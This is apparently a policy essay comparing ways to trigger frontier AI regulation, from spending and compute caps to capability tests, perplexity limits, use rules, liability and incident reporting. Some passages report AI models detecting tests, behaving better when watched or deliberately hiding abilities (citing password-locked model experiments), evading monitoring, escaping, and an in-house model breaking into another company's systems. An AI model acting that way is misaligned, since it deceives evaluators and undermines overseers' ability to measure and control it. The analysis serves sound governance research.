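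A spending trigger is also hard to apply consistently across countries. Outsiders can estimate the training compute of an open model from its size and the number of training tokens, but they can't see a private foreign company's payroll. Engineers also cost less in some countries, so the same research could put an American firm above $1 billion and a foreign one below it.

### Models used only in-house

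A company can make extensive use of a model it never sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Under rules that regulate the developer instead of the model, the company's duties would apply whether or not it released the model, and its regular reports would have to include models in storage or still in training.

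The state laws partly shift regulation from the model to the developer. Illinois's SB 315 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This covers in-house use, but only of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may cover models a company never releases, even though the Act starts from models that a provider places on the European market. The article responds to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role.

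One of the Act's recitals gives this view some support. It exempts a provider's own model from the model duties when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an in-house model is essential to a product if it writes much of the code for the next commercial model. If the in-house model breaks into another company's computers, it may affect the rights of people whose data are stored there.

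However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's models were taking part in an evaluation. The exclusion fits a model under evaluation better than a finished model that employees use every day. A recital also can't override the Act's articles, so companies and the Commission may disagree about whether the Act covers these models until a court decides. Regulating the company would avoid the dispute, because its duties wouldn't depend on whether anyone had placed the model on a market.

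### Small firms, subsidiaries and harmless projects

The most common complaint about company triggers is that a small company can also produce a dangerous model. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the California and New York bills focused on large developers and overlooked smaller developers' models and people who later modify models. The argument is correct, though it also suits the association's larger members. Caputo (2025) explains that large pretraining runs let governments focus on the few big companies best able to bear the burden, and warns of serious consequences for such rules if progress comes from other methods.

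Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to firms well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for those firms. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in defending critical infrastructure. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because new kinds of risk will probably appear at those companies first.

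A company could also try to avoid a spending limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to work even better in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

The state laws already count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are controlled by the same owner. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors. Suppose a technology company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of a startup that has a frontier model and $60 million in revenue. If the investor controls the startup, the startup is a large developer.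 The definition doesn't give a percentage, so control may depend on board seats and voting agreements that outsiders can't see.

Rules that apply to a whole company can also burden low-risk work. A large developer may have hundreds of projects, and a team building a translation tool shouldn't need the same safety case as one training the company's best model. Legislators can limit this burden by requiring reports on major new capabilities instead of on every project, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Incentives near the spending threshold are harder to deal with. A company that spends $950 million might delay a project to stay below $1 billion, and it might choose to delay safety research if that counts towards the total.

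### A cap on compute for capability research

In November 2026 several researchers proposed distinguishing, within companies, between work that makes AI more capable and all other work. They want to "pace" AI, which Lifland (2026) defines in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

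Lifland's first step is for companies to report regularly how they use their compute and for outside auditors to check the reports. Without this, a company that agreed to a limit could do the forbidden work on chips nobody was monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a snapshot of such figures, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

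*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) adds a cap on the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities, and illustrates it with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the answers later go into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
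| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability compute, the total of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. On their blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

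The cap would cover more of a company's work than the limit on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, because Dean and Larsen would count both pretraining and reinforcement learning. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a loss limit while putting far more compute into that later stage.

### What counts as improving capabilities

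Dean and Larsen define capability compute as any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute used to train more capable models, experiment on algorithms and data, produce training data, and run models in-house for any of these purposes. They acknowledge that the term is hard to define precisely. Companies would log every job, and AI systems and people would work together to classify them.

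In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition for which limiting the covered activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to get around it. Experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given job. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield would exclude some work so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and outside customers can keep using the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

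They prefer false positives to false negatives. If the rule wrongly counts a safety project as capability research, the company loses some room under the cap. If it wrongly exempts a kind of capability research, the company can move a lot of compute into the exempt category, and the cap stops working. Erben and colleagues counted all compute behind a model's weights unless a clear criterion excluded it, for the same reason.

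But false positives do harm too. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk scenario. These figures depend heavily on the values Gan assumes, but they show why a rule that discouraged safety research could defeat its own purpose. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed split in advance has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability.

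Research often shifts between safety and capabilities after it begins. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn awkward text predictors into products such as ChatGPT. A tool that shows researchers why a model makes mistakes can help them correct a dangerous tendency or raise the model's test scores. An auditor's classification of either project could have been correct when the project began and wrong a year later.

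AI agents make the classification even harder. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a proposed ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Both would count as capability work under Dean and Larsen's broad definition. Classification is difficult when one agent fixes a billing system in the morning and a training program in the afternoon, because the company has to divide its compute between the two. An answer to a customer can also change category months later, when the company trains on it.

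Dean and Larsen would have each company publish descriptions of about 30 exempt projects per report, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If capability work made up 10% of the exempt compute, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be

1 − 0.9^30 = 96%.

At 2% it would be 45%, although reports every two weeks would soon compensate for the lower figure. Sampling finds hidden projects only if a reader can recognise them from the description. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a true share of 21% could appear to be 15%.

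The cap would also allow more compute for capability research as companies grew. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capability compute by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute tripled every year, its capability compute would return to its earlier level in about 16 months (ln 4.4 / ln 3 years) without breaking the rule. Better algorithms would let the company achieve more with that amount.

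Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This is reasonable while progress depends on large experiments. If agents could find better training methods through small experiments or mathematical reasoning, the most important capability research might barely appear in the compute totals. To make the definition easier to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development. That would remove many disputes, but a company would then have to fit much of its safety research under the same cap as the work that makes its models more powerful.

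## Regulating by measured capability and by use

Training compute, revenue and research budgets are proxies. A legislature could instead attach duties to what a system can do, what people use it for, or the harm it causes. Such rules depend less on how engineers build the system, so they should last longer, but they require harder measurements.

| Rule | What somebody measures | When | Who measures | What follows |
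|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can help with a dangerous task | During or after training, ideally before release | The developer or outside testers | Stronger safeguards, or no release |
| Rule on use | What a person or company does with the system | Before or during use | The user and a sector regulator | Conditions, fines or a ban |
| Liability | Damage, and a defect or carelessness behind it | After the harm | A court | Compensation |
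| Incident reporting | An event such as an injury, a break-in or a near miss | Hours or days afterwards | Whoever runs the system | Investigation, repairs or a recall |

### Capability thresholds in company policies

The largest developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known biological threat. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and also during development if the model is "Critical".

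Trying to make a real weapon would be too dangerous a test, so developers use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems. A capability threshold therefore also relies on a proxy, though a much closer one than compute. Test results are often unclear. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. A regulator could likewise require safeguards unless the developer shows that a model is below the threshold.

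OpenAI can rewrite its framework, and it reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 gives such frameworks some legal force. A large developer's framework must define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company can face a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

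None of the laws compared here specifies a capability test and a score that would trigger a legal duty. The EU comes closest, because "high-impact capabilities" is the legal criterion for its top tier and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The 2023 US executive order also defined the models of concern by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to design biological weapons. It set compute thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, and those thresholds were still in place when President Trump revoked the order.

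### What METR found in November 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has spent years on the kind of measurement such a law would need. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is a time horizon like the one AISI used, but for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time instead of 80%. The usual method fits a curve to many test results:

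chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-shaped curve.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so a test suite built around one-week tasks would need ten-week tasks a year later. Testers also have to find out how long each task takes people. Paying three specialists an illustrative $100 an hour for ten 40-hour weeks would cost $120,000 for a single task.

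METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the estimate is uncertain because testers have few long tasks and often guess how long those tasks take humans. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

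*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how the human times were handled, but that a systematic error in those times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This level of precision is good enough for forecasting but awkward for a law, which has to classify individual models.

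Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also don't mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

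METR's update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No program can mark such work, so the result depends partly on the human judges. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other work.

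The gap between tests and ordinary work can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A regulator worried about AI that automates research should probably give more weight to the companies' figures. Benchmarks may be a better guide to hacking ability, because an attacker can tell at once whether the code worked, as in an automatically scored test.

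### Tools, effort and recognition of tests

A model's score also depends on how testers run it. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% with a different scaffold, so a legal threshold of 60% would have placed the same weights below the line with one scaffold and above it with the other. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for not testing Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and attributes much of the improvement in real-world capabilities between April and December 2025 to such tools. A law could specify the scaffold along with the score, but it would become outdated when the scaffold did.

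Effort matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose testers run an agent 50 times on a simulated attack and it fails every time. Its true success rate p could still be 5.8%, the value at which

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05.

At that rate, an attacker who also made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. If each run cost $250, testing one attack would cost about $750,000.

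A capability trigger also changes what developers want from a test. Today they advertise high scores, but if a high score on a dangerous task meant months of delay, a company would have a reason to stop improving its scaffold early or to test with a small token budget. Outside testers have less reason to do this, but they depend on developers for access. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A government could demand the evidence and keep it confidential, but outside researchers still couldn't check its conclusions.

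Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately fail to show an ability. Testers can partly deal with deliberate failure by briefly training the model on good solutions first. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless a prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations often brought the abilities back. Such training helps less when a model behaves better under test than in real use, because it also changes the behaviour the testers want to observe.

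### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that avoids tasks altogether. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If a text has n tokens, and the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came i-th, then

loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) / n

perplexity = e^loss.

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, the loss is (ln 64) / 3 ≈ 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

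OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Starting point of the published data |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
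| Recent models | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a method to succeed the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that Pachocki doesn't specify the limit or who would verify it. Pachocki proposes an industry standard, but a legislature could adopt the same measure.

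Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger pretrained model with less compute. Developers can also measure it with little compute before the later stages of training. It still distinguishes between models that score nearly perfectly on older benchmarks.

There may be little time to agree on a limit. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, a developer's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the slower rate.

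### Pachocki's caveats

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. A safety team can't tell from them which dangerous tasks a model can do. They don't measure progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

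The first difficulty is partly arithmetic. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a text, with −ln P = 1,200. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model looks much closer to the limit, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also have to test on the same text, which an outside body would have to keep secret so that nobody trained on it.

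### A new line between pretraining and later training

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) also reports the objections that companies can change the loss figure through their training setup or the test format, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

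OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's capability index show what a limit could miss. The last column shows the result of applying a hypothetical rule against any model with a loss below 0.89.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which are more capable, because OpenAI improved them mainly after pretraining. It therefore restores the distinction between pretraining and later training that California and the EU avoided by counting both. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all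 of OpenAI's progress in that period.

The decline in OpenAI's loss accelerated in 2026, but METR's and Epoch AI's capability indexes show no matching acceleration. METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

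A developer could move the line between pretraining and fine-tuning. It can add worked solutions at the end of pretraining or save them for fine-tuning, and it chooses which version of the model to call pretrained. Distilling a teacher model's answers into the model after that point wouldn't change the measured loss.

### Qualified support from the AI Futures Project

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They prefer some other proposals for slowing AI, and they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to be trained further into a superhuman AI researcher.

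A company could easily cheat on a capability test based on perplexity by making its model look worse than it is. A model that never used the letter Z could still be capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would catch this, but subtler tricks are harder to spot. If a developer made a model give one token in fifty a hundredth of its proper probability, the loss would rise by ln 100 / 50, or 0.09, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

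Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. Capabilities could then jump if somebody stole those algorithms or the industry relaxed the limit. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too, but they argue that even a temporary delay can be worthwhile.

The objection about later training is the most serious for a law, because developers have strong commercial reasons to do more of it anyway. Perplexity would be more useful as one sign that a model needs testing than as the sole limit on what companies may build. Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Judging by METR's experience, the last of these will be especially hard to measure.

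### Rules on use

A rule on use applies to an activity such as hiring or lending, so it can work without a definition of AI. In American employment law, for example, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a selection procedure probably has an adverse impact if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio of their success rates is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold whether the employer used a spreadsheet, a small classifier or a team of agents.

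The employer also knows that it is hiring, so the rule doesn't depend on how a vendor describes a general assistant. The vendor can be responsible too. In 2024 a federal court in California let a rejected applicant's discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a software company, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Such rules still need enforcement, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on unequal results less priority, which left more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

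Sector rules work less well against someone who has no licence to lose and hides their use of AI. They can still help where a dangerous project needs something from a legitimate business. For example, many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. This check applies regardless of which AI model, if any, produced the sequence.

But engineering change can weaken this kind of rule too. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After the suppliers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A rule requiring suppliers to keep their screening effective would survive such a change better than one listing forbidden sequences.

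### Liability and incident reporting

Courts can usually decide who must pay for harm without classifying the model. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and didn't need to know which model the chatbot used.

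Proving why a complex system caused an injury can be much harder. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps by letting courts presume a product was defective in some technically complex cases and order companies to disclose evidence. But it covers harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, and generally leaves discrimination and purely financial losses to other laws.

Liability can also prevent harm, because companies take care to avoid paying, but this incentive is weak for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is about $2 million. Compulsory insurance would bring the two figures closer if an insurer would sell enough of it, though no payment can undo a large loss of life.

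Incident reporting acts sooner, as long as one failure is a sign that others are likely. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, whatever software the car runs. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit the person and dragged them about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to the regulator had left out the dragging.

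That system depends on crashes that are visible and usually small. For AI that could cause a catastrophe, reports of near misses are more useful. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI laws could require reports of escapes and attempts to evade monitoring even when no one has been hurt, whatever the model's training compute. These reports would still come too late if the first serious failure were irreversible.

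### A filter, then tests, then duties in use

The measures can offset some of one another's weaknesses if a law applies them in sequence. The law could follow Heim and Koessler's plan, which starts with an easily applied filter and then uses tests, and add duties that apply when a system is used to address what the tests missed.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and thorough testing costs $1 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. A filter that flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones would select 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, and testing those 67 would cost $67 million. If the tests detect 90% of the dangerous models that reach them, regulators would find about 16 of the 20.

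If algorithmic progress reduces the filter's success rate from 90% to 50%, regulators find only 9 dangerous models. The testing bill falls only to $59 million, so they can't tell from their spending that the filter is failing. They could check for this by testing some of the models the filter cleared. A random sample of fifty would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten dangerous models it missed.

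The filter would work better if a model could qualify through any one of several triggers: its training compute, its developer's research spending, its perplexity or a high score on a short automated test. The test could catch an efficient model that a small company trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, though the filter would still miss some cases.

| Case | Why the filter could miss it | What might still catch it |
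|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model that somebody fine-tuned to remove its refusals | The change is cheap and barely affects general test scores | The host's monitoring, if the user doesn't run the model privately |
| A specialised biological model | It does badly on general tests and may use little compute | A separate filter for biology; screening of DNA orders |
| A model used only in-house | Its developer may never report it | Inspections and regular reports that cover the whole company |
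| A model that improves with a new scaffold | It was below the line at release | Repeated tests; incident reports |
| Agents from several companies that cause harm together | Each one may pass its own tests | Incident reports from the companies that deploy them |

Using several triggers would also flag a larger number of harmless models, so each trigger should lead first to a short test and only then to expensive duties. If someone runs the fine-tuned model privately, the layers may not be enough. Protection then depends on the intended target, such as a hospital that has patched its software, or on a supplier that refuses to fill a dangerous order.
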